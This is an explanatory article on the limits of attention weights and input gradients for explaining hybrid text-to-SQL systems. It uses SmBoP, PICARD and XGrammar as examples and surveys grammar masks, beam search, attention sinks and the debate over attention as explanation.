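# Why attention weights and input gradients can fail to explain systems that combine a transformer with other components

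## Hybrid systems and three ways of scoring their inputs

Attribution methods score each part of an AI system's input by how much it contributed to a particular output. Several common methods take these scores from a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. But many working systems are hybrid systems, whose output depends on both a transformer and other components, such as grammar rules, filters that discard invalid candidates, or a search procedure that assembles the answer from parts. The question of whether scores taken from the transformer can explain the whole system's output came up in research on text-to-SQL, the task of translating ordinary-language questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

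Take the question "What are the names of actors older than 60?" Rubin and Berant (2020), in *SmBoP*, a paper about a text-to-SQL system of the same name, pair it with this query:

`SELECT name FROM actor WHERE age ≥ 60`

Some parts of the query clearly match words in the question: "names" goes with the column `name`, "actors" with the table `actor`, and the number is unchanged. The column `age` is harder to trace because the word "age" does not occur in the question, so "older" presumably led to it. The operator does not match the wording, since "older than 60" means more than 60 and the query selects 60 or more. The grammar that Rubin and Berant print for their system has ≤, ≥, = and ≠ as its comparisons but no strict "greater than", so under that grammar no wording of the question could have put a > into the query. A list of scores for the question's nine words would not reveal that a grammar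 rule accounts for this part of the query.

### From question to query

A text-to-SQL system receives two inputs, the question and the database schema. The schema lists the database's tables, the columns in each table, and the links between columns of different tables. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) defines the task as finding the query Q with the highest probability given the question q and the schema S. In its example, the question is "How many orders were placed in 2023?" and the schema has a table `Orders` with a column `year`. The system has to map "how many" to the counting function `COUNT(*)` and "in 2023" to the condition `year = 2023`.

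Early systems did this with hand-written templates. Current ones use language models, often combined with other components that may select the relevant tables and columns, repair a faulty query, or choose among several candidates. Some systems run a draft query and feed the result or the error message back to the model. Hybrid systems are therefore common in this field, and SmBoP is an older and simpler one.

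A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, it may split "apple" into "ap" and "ple". The transformer then represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. SmBoP feeds the question and the schema through its transformer together, so the numbers for "older" and the column `age` can affect each other.

This mixing happens in attention heads. For every token position, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. (This "query" has nothing to do with database queries.) To update one position, the head compares that position's query vector q with the key vector k of every position it can draw on. The lecture notes *Transformers and Attention* give the resulting weight on position i as

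αᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. The formula, known as a softmax, turns any set of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If three positions have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then adds up the three value vectors in those proportions. An attention weight is thus the share with which one position draws on another, in one head. A transformer has many heads in each layer and many layers, so a single run yields a great number of such weights.

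After the last layer, the model computes logits, the raw scores of the candidates for the next step of the output. The candidates are tokens in a chatbot and pieces of a database query in SmBoP. A second softmax can turn logits into probabilities, and a procedure called decoding uses these scores to produce a finished output. Greedy decoding takes the best candidate at every step. Beam search keeps a fixed number K of candidates, called the beam, and continues from all of them. Systems often apply grammar rules during decoding. SmBoP, for instance, sets the score of any combination that breaks its type rules to minus infinity.

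A gradient is a local rate of change. It measures how fast a function's output would rise or fall if an input changed slightly from its current value. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the function climbs from 0 to about 0.993, close to its upper limit of 1. Its slope is 5 at x = 0 but only about 0.034 at x = 1. Someone who measured the slope at x = 1 would conclude that x hardly matters, although x accounts for the whole climb.

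### Three families of attribution

Sarpong and Commey define attribution as splitting the credit for a single prediction among the features of the input. This requires a number to split, and choosing that number is the first item on their checklist for published studies. For the actors question, one could explain the model's score for the column `age` at one step, the score of the complete query, or whether the final SQL stays the same (1 if it does, 0 if not). A word can matter to one of these quantities and not to another. The first two are scores inside the model, while the third is defined only for the system as a whole.

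Attention-based methods score input tokens by their attention weights. An analyst runs the system once, collects the weights on each token and combines them, for example by averaging over heads or by attention rollout, which multiplies the weights through successive layers. This takes little extra computation, since the model has to compute the weights anyway. But a weight measures how much one position drew on another, while the effect on the output depends on all the computation that follows. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which proposes a gradient-based alternative, argues that attention scores do not directly measure the causal influence of input tokens. Sarpong and Commey call attention "at best a partial" attribution.

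Gradient-based methods start from a chosen model score, usually a logit or the log-probability of a token, and compute its derivative with respect to the embedding of each input token. Each of these input gradients is a vector, which the analyst reduces to one number, for instance by taking its length. A token gets a high number if a tiny change in its embedding would change the model's score a lot. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers often consider these methods more faithful than attention because they directly track the model's sensitivity to its inputs. The basic version requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. It also requires a score that varies smoothly with the embeddings. The text of a finished SQL query doesn't provide one, because it changes in discrete steps.

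In perturbation-based methods, the analyst changes the input, runs the system again and compares the two outputs, without looking inside the system. For example, the analyst can delete "older" from the actors question and check whether `age` is still in the query. The comparison requires an output measure, which is a number computed from the output. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls the functions that compute this number scalarizers, and several of its scalarizers need only the output text. In the simplest scheme, leave-one-out, a word's score is the output measure for the original input minus the output measure with that word changed. LIME, a widely used method, changes many random subsets of words and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP estimates each word's Shapley value, which is its average effect on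 the output measure over all possible orders of adding the words. Other methods replace a word with a likely alternative, because deletion can leave a sentence that no longer makes sense.

The families also differ in the access they require. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that someone who can reach a model only through a commercial interface gets neither its gradients nor its attention weights. That person has to use perturbation or ask the model to explain itself. According to the same paper, perturbation is prohibitively resource-intensive for systems that generate text. Exact Shapley values for a 12-word question would take up to 4,096 runs, one for every subset of the words.

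### Faithfulness and plausibility

Attribution methods often rank the same words differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They add that some disagreement is expected because the methods compute different things. Still, choosing one ranking over another requires a standard.

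In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers had been conflating two standards for explanations. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people think should matter, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what determined the output.

The actors question shows how plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Most people would mark "names", "actors", "older" and "60" as the important words, so an attribution that gives those four the highest scores is plausible. But if `age` is the only numerical column in the table, and the system returns the same query for the ungrammatical question "What are the names of actors 60?", then the words "older than" made no difference and the high score for "older" looks unfaithful. Conversely, if deleting "What" changes the query, a high score for "What" may be faithful even though it will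 look like a mistake to a reader.

Even the conclusion about "older" rests on a single deletion test. The word may have contributed in the original run, with "60" compensating only after "older" was deleted. Nobody can directly observe what determined a large network's output, so researchers rely on proxies such as deletion, and these can disagree. The November 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, because no method is completely faithful and a critic can nearly always find a counterexample. They instead ask how faithful a method is and how often.

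### The argument against attention and gradients

In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023) examined whether text-to-SQL systems make errors when they rely on different words than people do. Two annotators marked the important words in 200 questions. To compare these with the words that mattered to SmBoP, the researchers had to choose an attribution method.

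In section 4.1.3, Ning and colleagues argue that methods based on self-attention or gradients do not suit a model with components other than a transformer, because "attention or gradient does not represent the attention for the entire model". The first "attention" in that quotation means the weights inside the transformer, and the second means something like attribution, the importance of each word to the system. They note that SmBoP builds a query from small pieces upwards and uses predefined rules to filter out invalid queries. From this they conclude that transformer attention and simple gradients cannot accurately represent the whole system, and they choose a perturbation method that treats SmBoP as a black box.

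They did not compute SmBoP's attention weights or gradients to compare with the perturbation scores. That is understandable, since the paper is about query errors and the choice of method was a preliminary step. But their reasoning for that choice, if it holds, applies to nearly every system that wraps a language model in other software, so it deserves more scrutiny than two paragraphs could give it. It contains three claims that need different kinds of evidence.

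One claim is that attention weights and input gradients describe only part of a hybrid system. Checking it means tracing how the system gets from question to answer and identifying which steps a given score leaves out.

Scores with this gap do not necessarily mislead people about the output. If the rules for the actors question remove only candidates that the transformer ranked near the bottom, the transformer's ranking determines the query, and an explanation of the transformer may be good enough. But if a rule removed the top-ranked candidate, scores for that candidate would explain a query that the system never returned. How often the rules change the result has to be measured, and it can vary from one question to the next.

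Even if attention weights and input gradients fail to explain these systems, black-box perturbation may not be the right replacement. An analyst could instead repair the older methods, for example by computing gradients of a score that already takes the rules into account. Perturbation also has weaknesses. Its results depend on how the analyst changes the words and on the output measure, and a mangled question may be unlike anything in the system's training data.

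Perturbation can also be expensive, as Ning and colleagues found. The most accurate system in their study was DIN-SQL with GPT-4, which surrounds a language model with steps for breaking up the task, linking it to the schema and correcting the result. This hybrid system is closed, so neither attention weights nor gradients were available. Perturbation would have taken millions of calls to GPT-4, so they left the system out of this part of the study.

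## How grammar rules, filters and bottom-up search shape the output

Software around a transformer can change the output by forbidding some of the transformer's candidates, limiting how many remain, assembling the answer from smaller pieces, or adding text that no neural network has scored. SmBoP does all of these to some degree. A single formula describes the simplest case, forbidding candidates.

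### Grammar masks

At each step of decoding, a grammar mask sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity. The softmax then turns the remaining logits into probabilities. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, give a formula for the new probability of a permitted token v, which amounts to

q(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

where z_v is the transformer's logit for v and the sum runs over the permitted tokens w only. Every forbidden token gets a probability of exactly zero.

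Suppose a model has only three tokens to choose from, a, b and c, with logits of 3, 2 and 1. These are their probabilities without a mask and with two different masks:

| Token | Logit | No mask | a forbidden | c forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.731 |
| b | 2 | 0.245 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| c | 1 | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0 |

Forbidding token a triples the probability of b, although the transformer's logit for b is still 2. The ratio between b and c stays at about 2.7 to 1, because a mask preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens, as Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) point out in *XGrammar*. With greedy decoding, the output changes from a to b. Forbidding c instead also changes the probabilities and their derivatives, but the output is still a. If the grammar permits only one token, that token gets a probability of 1 whatever its logit.

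The grammar permits a token if at least one legal query starts with the text so far plus that token. It permits the end-of-output token only when the text so far is a complete query. Alpay and Senturk prove from these conditions that every output that ends is legal. However, the grammar in *Beam Search, Self-Consistency, and the Limits of Inference-Time Scaling for Grammar-Constrained Text-to-SQL* (2026) never forces a query to stop, so the query's length depends on the transformer and the beam search.

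The tokens that the mask forbids depend on the grammar, the output so far and, in most text-to-SQL systems, the names in the schema. The question can influence the mask only indirectly, through the tokens the system has already produced. Because the schema is also an input, renaming a column can change the output through the mask even if the transformer's logits hardly move. Attribution scores for the question's words would not include that effect.

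How the rules are written does not affect the mask. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars that generate the same strings permit the same tokens at every step, even if one takes far longer to process.

### Filtering a query while the model writes it

In 2021, text-to-SQL researchers who wanted valid queries mostly either designed special decoders that could produce only grammatical output or let an ordinary language model write whole queries and then discarded the invalid ones. In *PICARD*, Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021) instead attached a parser to the decoding loop of T5, Google's family of general-purpose language models. They trained T5 on Spider, a benchmark of questions and SQL queries whose test databases do not appear in the training data. Without the parser, 12% of the queries from T5-3B, the largest version they used, failed to run.

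PICARD filters candidate tokens by rank and then by validity. At each step, it takes the k most probable next tokens (k = 2 in the main experiments), and the parser tries to extend the unfinished query with each of them. Tokens that fail get a score of minus infinity, as do all tokens outside the top k, which the parser never checks.

PICARD departs slightly from the formula above because it filters log-probabilities after the softmax and does not rescale those of the tokens that pass. If the parser rejects token a in the three-token example, b keeps its probability of 0.245 instead of rising to 0.731. Greedy decoding would pick b in either case. But beam search ranks unfinished queries by the sum of their log-probabilities, so each time the parser rejects a highly ranked token, the query's total is lower than it would be with rescaling.

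PICARD has three levels of strictness, the lowest of which checks only spelling and names. For the Spider question "What are the email, cell phone and home phone of each professional?", T5-Large wrote the column name `cell_phone`, but the database has no such column, and the correct one is `cell_number`. The wording of the question presumably led to `cell_phone`, so an explanation of the model's top-ranked token would be about a name that PICARD keeps out of the output.

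PICARD's middle level checks grammatical structure, such as missing or misplaced clauses. The strictest level also checks that the tables in the query contain the columns it selects. When asked "What are the makers and models?", T5-Large selected `maker` and `model` from the table `car_makers`, but in that database only `model_list` has both columns. PICARD can reject this query only after the parser has read the table name, which comes after the column names. It may therefore reject a query at one token because of a combination of earlier tokens that were each acceptable when the model generated them.

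With the strictest checks and a beam of four, only 2% of T5-3B's outputs were unusable, because the search had ended without a valid query. Accuracy rose too. Scholak and colleagues measured exact match, which requires the same query as the reference answer after some normalization and ignores literal values such as 60. On Spider's development set, when the models saw only the schema and not the database contents, the results were:

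| Model | Exact match without PICARD | With PICARD |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 57.2% | 65.8% |
| T5-Large | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| T5-3B | 69.9% | 74.1% |

The smallest model with PICARD slightly outperformed the next larger one without it. The table also gives a rough idea of how often the filter changed the final query. For T5-Base, it must have changed at least 8.6% of the queries, since accuracy rose by that many points. The share is probably higher, because replacing an invalid query with a valid but wrong one leaves accuracy unchanged. For T5-3B, the 12% of queries that failed to run without PICARD are likely a better estimate than the 4.2-point gain in accuracy. The transformer's own ranking may well have produced the final query in most of the remaining cases, but an analyst could not identify those cases from attention weights or gradients alone.

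The filter's effect also depends on the search it is used with. Scholak and colleagues tried checking a query only when the model was about to end it. This helped much less than checking every token, and the gap began to shrink only with large beams. If the beam holds four unfinished queries and all four contain an early mistake, a check at the end will reject them all. Earlier systems that filtered only finished queries used beams of between 16 and 100 for this reason. T5 without PICARD did not benefit from a larger beam. It would therefore be hard to separate the filter's share of the gain from the beam's.

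The main difficulty in applying a mask to a current large model is speed. An engine has to classify all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary at every step. The model's tokens also do not match the grammar's symbols, because one token may contain several symbols or only part of one, as Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) explain in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*.

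XGrammar, Dong and colleagues' engine, classifies most tokens in advance. For a JSON grammar, fewer than 1% of Llama 3.1's tokens need to be checked during decoding. The CPU computes the mask while the GPU computes the logits, so the mask adds almost no time. In one test, the time per token rose from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds.

The mask raised the share of well-formed function calls, which are structured commands to other software, from 62% to 100% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. It must therefore have changed at least 38% of the outputs. Some of these changes were probably superficial, since the model often failed by adding an explanation around an otherwise usable answer.

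An engine's mask may also differ from the grammar its users wrote. Park and colleagues found that some existing engines wrongly forbade legal tokens. Anyone investigating why a token is missing from an output should therefore inspect the mask the engine applied as well as the grammar.

A query can follow the grammar and still fail when it is run. *GRID* (2026) describes a system that combines a SQL grammar with lists of the names in each database, so that every query parses and every name exists. When Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, answered all 1,034 questions in Spider's development set under these constraints, 91.3% of its queries ran. One retry, with the error descriptions added to the prompt, raised the figure to 94.5%. During the retry, the non-neural component affects the transformer's input as well as its output, so attention weights or gradients from that run would divide the attribution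 between the user's words and the error descriptions.

### SmBoP's encoder and starting pieces

PICARD and XGrammar both filter text that a transformer generates from left to right. SmBoP instead builds a query by joining small finished pieces (bottom-up composition), so it has no left-to-right text to filter. This is faster because the network can process all pieces of the same size in parallel. Rubin and Berant found SmBoP's decoder 2.2 times as fast on average as a comparable left-to-right one.

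For the question "What are the names of actors older than 60?", the first relevant computation happens before any neural network runs. SmBoP's encoder follows the design in *RAT-SQL* (Wang, Shin and colleagues, 2019), in which a program compares every run of one to five words in the question with every table and column name and labels each pair as an exact match, a partial match or no match. RAT-SQL first reduces words to their dictionary forms, so "names" would match the column `name` and "actors" would match the table `actor`, but "older" would match nothing.

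Another comparison matches question words to values stored in the database. If the table includes a 60-year-old actor, this can link "60" in the question to the column `age`. Rubin and Berant's published code likewise loads values from the tables and calculates their similarity to the question in advance. SmBoP's query may therefore depend on the contents of the database as well as on the question and the schema. Deleting or replacing words in the question would leave those contents unchanged.

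These matches enter the transformer through its attention formula. In a relation-aware layer, the score before the softmax is

eᵢⱼ = qᵢ · (kⱼ + rᵢⱼ) / √d

where qᵢ and kⱼ are the query and key vectors of positions i and j, and rᵢⱼ is a vector that stands for the relation between the two positions, for instance "this question word exactly matches that column name". The head adds a similar vector to the value vector. The system learns these relation vectors during training, but string comparison determines which pairs of positions get which vector. An attention weight from "names" to `name` is thus partly a result of the string match.

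*Encoding Database Schemas with Relation-Aware Self-Attention for Text-to-SQL Parsers* (Shin, 2019) used relation vectors mainly for the structure of the schema, such as two columns belonging to the same table. Wang and colleagues added string matches because, in their experiments, ordinary self-attention did not detect identical words in the question and the schema. When they removed the relations between the question and the schema, exact match on Spider's development set fell from 55.1% to 40.4%. Linking question words to database values in the full model raised it to 60.5%.

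That is a large contribution from a step that involves no learning. But it comes from a version of RAT-SQL without a pretrained language model, and SmBoP's encoder may rely less on string matches. The encoder consists of GraPPa, a 24-layer transformer already trained to align questions with queries, and eight relation-aware layers on top. The link from "older" to `age` has to come from these learned parts. Wang and colleagues report that RAT-SQL got a very similar phrase, "older than 21", wrong because turning it into `age > 21` takes background knowledge.

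After 32 layers, the encoder outputs a vector for each question word and one for each table and column. SmBoP then fills its starting beam with K = 30 pieces. A small network scores each table and column, and the 15 best go into the beam. The other 15 places go to spans of the question that may be database values, such as "60". Each span's score is the probability that a value starts at its first word multiplied by the probability that one ends at its last.

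The model learns both kinds of score, but not the cutoff of 15. If `age` ranked 16th among the tables and columns, it would be missing from the beam and no later step could bring it back. This rarely happens, as Rubin and Berant found every necessary piece in the starting beam for 98.3% of the development questions.

SmBoP also copies values from the question, so it cannot produce a value that the question does not mention. This restriction is minor in Spider's training data, where the question contains all the required values in 98.2% of examples, but it could still cause some mistakes. Ning and colleagues later found that wrong values were SmBoP's most common kind of semantic error, occurring in 35.5% of its wrong queries, though they did not trace these errors to the copying rule.

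### Joining the pieces into a query

SmBoP represents a query as a tree. The leaves are tables, columns and values, and every other node is an operation that joins or modifies what lies below it. The tree for the actors question has three levels above the leaves:

1. The comparison ≥ joins `age` and 60 into the condition `age ≥ 60`.
2. An operation called selection applies this condition to the table `actor` and yields the rows for actors aged 60 or more.
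3. An operation called projection takes the column `name` from those rows.

All trees in the beam must have the same height, so SmBoP adds an operation, KEEP, that moves a tree up one level without changing it. While the parser builds the condition with ≥, it has to use KEEP to carry `actor` and `name` up. The column `name` goes through KEEP twice before projection uses it.

Each step starts with cross-attention from every tree in the beam to the words of the question. The query vector comes from the tree, and the keys and values come from the question words. Each tree i then has a vector zᵢ that represents the tree itself and a vector z′ᵢ that also contains information from the question.

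SmBoP next scores the frontier, the set of all trees that it could build from the beam with one more operation. For an operation b that joins trees i and j, the score is

s = w_b · FF([zᵢ; z′ᵢ; zⱼ; z′ⱼ])

Here the semicolons mean the four vectors are placed end to end, FF is a small neural network, and w_b is a learned vector for the operation. A similar formula covers operations on a single tree. With 30 trees in the beam, each joining operation has 900 ordered pairs. Rubin and Berant's grammar lists about twenty joining operations, so a single step can involve about 18,000 candidates.

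Many of these trees make no sense, and SmBoP's type rule removes them. Each tree's type is a constant (such as a column or a value), a set of constants, a condition, or a relation (a table or a set of rows). Selection requires a condition and a relation. Since the starting beam contains no conditions, the rule eliminates every use of selection in the first step. The rule has the same effect as a grammar mask, except that it forbids trees instead of tokens.

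The rule for comparisons requires two constants, so it allows both `age ≥ 60` and `name ≥ 60`. Only the learned scores can favour the sensible condition over the one that compares a name with a number. The rule also does not connect "older" with `age`, so it cannot determine which comparison the user means.

Of the trees that pass the type rule, SmBoP keeps the 30 with the highest scores in its beam and permanently discards the rest. Whether a tree stays in the beam therefore depends on the other trees' scores as well as its own. A change to the question might remove `age ≥ 60` from the beam without changing its score, by raising the scores of other trees. *Laziness Is a Virtue When It Comes to Compositionality* (Crouse, Kapanipathi and colleagues, 2023) describes a later bottom-up system that avoids this permanent loss by storing unused candidates efficiently, so that it can return to them.

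A one-layer transformer computes each surviving tree's vector for the next round from the vector of the operation and the vectors of the trees below it. For KEEP, the system copies the old vector instead.

SmBoP repeats this for T = 9 steps, the greatest tree height in the development set. The actors query is complete after three steps, so KEEP has to carry it through six more rounds of selection. The system then returns the highest-scoring tree in the last beam whose type is a relation. The condition `age ≥ 60` would not be eligible even if it had the highest score. A conversion program then turns the tree into SQL, adding the words `SELECT`, `FROM` and `WHERE`.

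### How much of SmBoP is learned

Learned and fixed computations alternate all the way through SmBoP:

| Stage | Learned | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the encoder | Nothing | String matches between the question, the schema and the database |
| Encoder | 32 transformer layers, including the vector for each type of relation | Which pairs of positions get which relation vector |
| Starting beam | Scores for tables, columns and spans | The cut at 15 of each kind; values only from the question |
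| Each of the nine steps | Cross-attention, scores for candidate trees, vectors for new trees | The list of operations, the type rule, the cut at 30 |
| Final choice | The scores | Only relations are eligible, and the highest score wins |
| Conversion to SQL | Nothing | The whole conversion |

The right-hand column has an entry at every stage, which supports Ning and colleagues' description of SmBoP as more than a transformer, but most of the fixed steps only limit the options or pick the highest score. Within those limits, learned scores determine which column, value and operation end up in the query. An unbroken chain of learned computations also runs from the question words to the score of the returned tree.

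Some other systems rely on rules much more than SmBoP does. Shin's decoder, for example, does not produce the `FROM` clause of a query. Hand-written rules add it afterwards, based on the columns in the rest of the query, so no score in the network corresponds directly to that clause. SmBoP is a weaker example of a hybrid system than Shin's, and weaker than the argument about it suggests.

Training also ties SmBoP's parts together. Rubin and Berant trained the encoder and decoder jointly. At every step, training puts all the correct pieces in the beam, fills the remaining places with the highest-scoring wrong ones, and rewards high probabilities for the correct trees in the next frontier. Those probabilities come from a softmax over the frontier, with the type rule already applied.

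PICARD is different in this respect, because T5 was trained without the filter. When PICARD rejects T5's highest-probability token, that token reflects what T5 learned to write. In SmBoP, a forbidden tree has a probability of zero during training, so training never pushes its raw score down, and the score could be high for no particular reason. If a forbidden tree has a higher raw score than the returned one, that does not show that the type rule blocked the output the network had learned to produce.

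Much of SmBoP's accuracy appears to come from its encoder. RAT-SQL with GraPPa has the same encoder but writes the query tree from the top down, one step at a time. On Spider's test set it reached 69.6% exact match, against 69.5% for SmBoP. Replacing the entire decoding procedure therefore made almost no difference to accuracy, although the two systems may have failed on different questions.

The other comparison is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. Removing cross-attention stops SmBoP's decoder from using the question words directly. Exact match on the development set fell only from 74.7% to 72.7%, and execution accuracy, the share of queries that return the right result from the database, fell from 75.0% to 74.8%. Rubin and Berant were surprised by how small these drops were. The result means the 30 starting vectors can carry nearly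 all the information about the question that the decoder needs. For example, the vector for `age` could already encode that the user wants people above a certain age.

The full system may still use its cross-attention heavily despite this result, because an ablated network can learn during training to make up for the missing part. But the result complicates any attempt to infer word importance from the decoder. If "older" has already influenced the vector for `age` inside the encoder, the word can affect the query even if no tree uses it later.

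SmBoP's mistakes show more about its search procedure. Rubin and Berant sorted 50 randomly chosen errors by hand. They classed 52% as search errors, mostly extra or missing table joins or `WHERE` conditions. Another 34% were schema errors, in which the query used a wrong table or column or lacked a necessary one. A further 12% were correct queries that the evaluation script failed to recognize.

"Search error" is a loose label here because it covers conditions lost when the network gave them a low score as well as those lost when 30 other trees happened to score slightly higher. Checking whether the correct query ever entered the beam measures the search more directly. It did at some step for 82.6% of the development questions, but SmBoP returned it for only 74.7%, so on about 8% of the questions the system built the correct query and returned a different one.

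Rubin and Berant also examined the first correct tree to drop out of the beam in each example. In 62% of cases, the system later used at least one of that tree's parts in a different, wrong combination. So the parts were often available, but the learned scores were higher for the wrong way of joining them. This suggests that the fixed limit on the beam did not cause most of these losses.

The limit on beam size still has some influence. Exact match fell from 74.7% to 73.8% with a beam of 20, and to 72.6% with a beam of 40. A larger beam should lose fewer correct pieces, so the drop at 40 suggests that the additional wrong trees hurt more than the extra room helped. Exact match rose to 79.1% when Rubin and Berant removed competitors by putting only the correct tables and columns into the starting beam, even though the ordinary starting beam already contained all the necessary pieces for nearly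 every question.

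## What attention weights measure and what they miss

Attention heads help build the vectors SmBoP uses to score its trees, so their weights are an obvious place to look for the words that led it to produce a query. But each weight covers only one step in one head.

### Inside one head

An attention weight contains no information about the value vector it multiplies. The three weights in the earlier example were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors all point the same way but have lengths of 0.1, 2 and 1, the weighted vectors have lengths of 0.067, 0.48 and 0.09. The second position supplies about 75% of the output and the first only about 11%, although the first has the largest weight.

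Direction matters as well, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine all three factors in one formula:

cⱼ = αⱼ · (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) · cos(o, vⱼ)

Here αⱼ is the attention weight on position j, vⱼ is the value vector after the head's final linear step, o is the output vector, and the double bars mean length. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. These contribution weights sum to 1, but some can be negative. If the third vector in the example points the opposite way, the contributions are about 0.15, 1.05 and −0.20.

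Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested this measure on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ranked the value vectors by importance, set the top-ranked ones to zero in every layer, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. A larger drop in performance indicates a better ranking. Raw attention weights gave the worst ranking, multiplying them by vector length improved it, and also accounting for direction gave the best ranking at every removal rate. The test removes vectors inside the heads and leaves the input words in place, so it doesn't directly show how well any of these measures would rank the words of a question.

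A word can also affect the output by changing the attention weights. If deleting "older" makes a head shift its attention from `age` to `name`, then "older" affected the output even if its own weight was tiny. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) separates the two effects by running each test twice, once with attention recomputed after words are removed and once with the attention weights kept from the original run. Only the second version isolates the content that a word passes on through its value vector.

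### Across heads and layers

Much of a transformer's computation bypasses the attention weights altogether. After each attention or feed-forward step, a standard transformer layer computes

x_new = LayerNorm(x + Step(x))

as Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, write in a survey of more than 200 studies. The x on its own is the residual connection. It carries a position's old vector forward, so a word's content survives at its own position even if every head gives it a weight of zero. The feed-forward step then transforms each position's vector separately. It can amplify or suppress whatever the attention heads brought in, and no attention weight reflects this.

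From the second layer on, the positions also stop corresponding to single words. By the time SmBoP's decoder draws on the position of "older", that position has been through 32 layers and may contain information about "60", `age` and `actor`. A high weight on it could mean that any of these was important. (Removing the decoder's attention to the question altogether cost SmBoP little accuracy, which suggests that most of this mixing happens earlier.)

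Researchers must also combine the weights into one score per word. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2025) notes that they use both the average and the maximum over heads, and that models with several layers require a further scheme. Averaging assumes that all heads are equally informative, which is doubtful. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which the language model Phi-3.5-mini read a report of an American football game and correctly answered that Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head in layer 19 had high weights on 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his three field goals. Two other heads had high weights on unrelated parts of the report, and the average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

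### Attention sinks

The mismatch between weight and contribution is most extreme in attention sinks, which are tokens that attract large weights while carrying little information. Su and colleagues report that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often has the largest weight in 98% of the heads. A common explanation is that softmax forces a head's weights to add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head, so the surplus tends to end up on a token that adds little to the output. The older encoders BERT and RoBERTa have sinks too, often on the markers that separate pieces of text, so SmBoP's encoder may well have them.

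The simple fix of dropping the first token and rescaling the other weights doesn't remove every sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens that behave normally through the early layers and become sinks in the middle of the network, in one example after layer 22. These secondary sinks are usually uninformative tokens and can occur anywhere in the text. Some models have none, and in small base models they are weak or absent.

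Sinks can still affect a head's output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that sinks' value vectors point against those of other tokens, so they partly cancel what the head would otherwise gather from many small weights. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most sinks have short value vectors and little influence, but one with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the sink pattern from a model did not improve its performance. A sink's raw weight usually exaggerates its contribution, but an analyst who deletes the sink may lose something the model uses.

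### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about attention weights well before they studied attention sinks. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace worked mostly with a single attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, a network that reads text word by word in both directions. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

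The first test used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Between attention weights and gradient scores, τ averaged 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. Agreement between attention weights and leave-one-out scores was similarly weak. Replacing the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately raised the agreement with gradients to about 0.65 on both tasks. This supports the suspicion that mixing information across words is a large part of the problem, since the BiLSTM's attention weights apply to positions that already contain information from other words.

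For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed and changed only the weights. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". Shuffling the weights at random changed the predicted probability of a positive review by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. For this review, they found a set that emphasized "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same prediction. Such alternatives existed for many examples in every dataset. The main exception was patients whom the network classified as diabetic. Their records tend to contain a few telltale words, and moving the weights away from these words changed the prediction.

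Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights by hand, separately for every text, whereas a trained network computes them with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. A yes-or-no classifier also reduces a film review, which averages 179 tokens, to one number, so one would expect many different weightings to yield the same number. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's view, a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

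"Attention is not not Explanation" also tested whether the tasks needed attention at all. When all attention weights were fixed at the same value, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that accounts for missed cases and false alarms) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes. The paper concluded that tasks like the news one cannot show whether attention weights explain a model's predictions.

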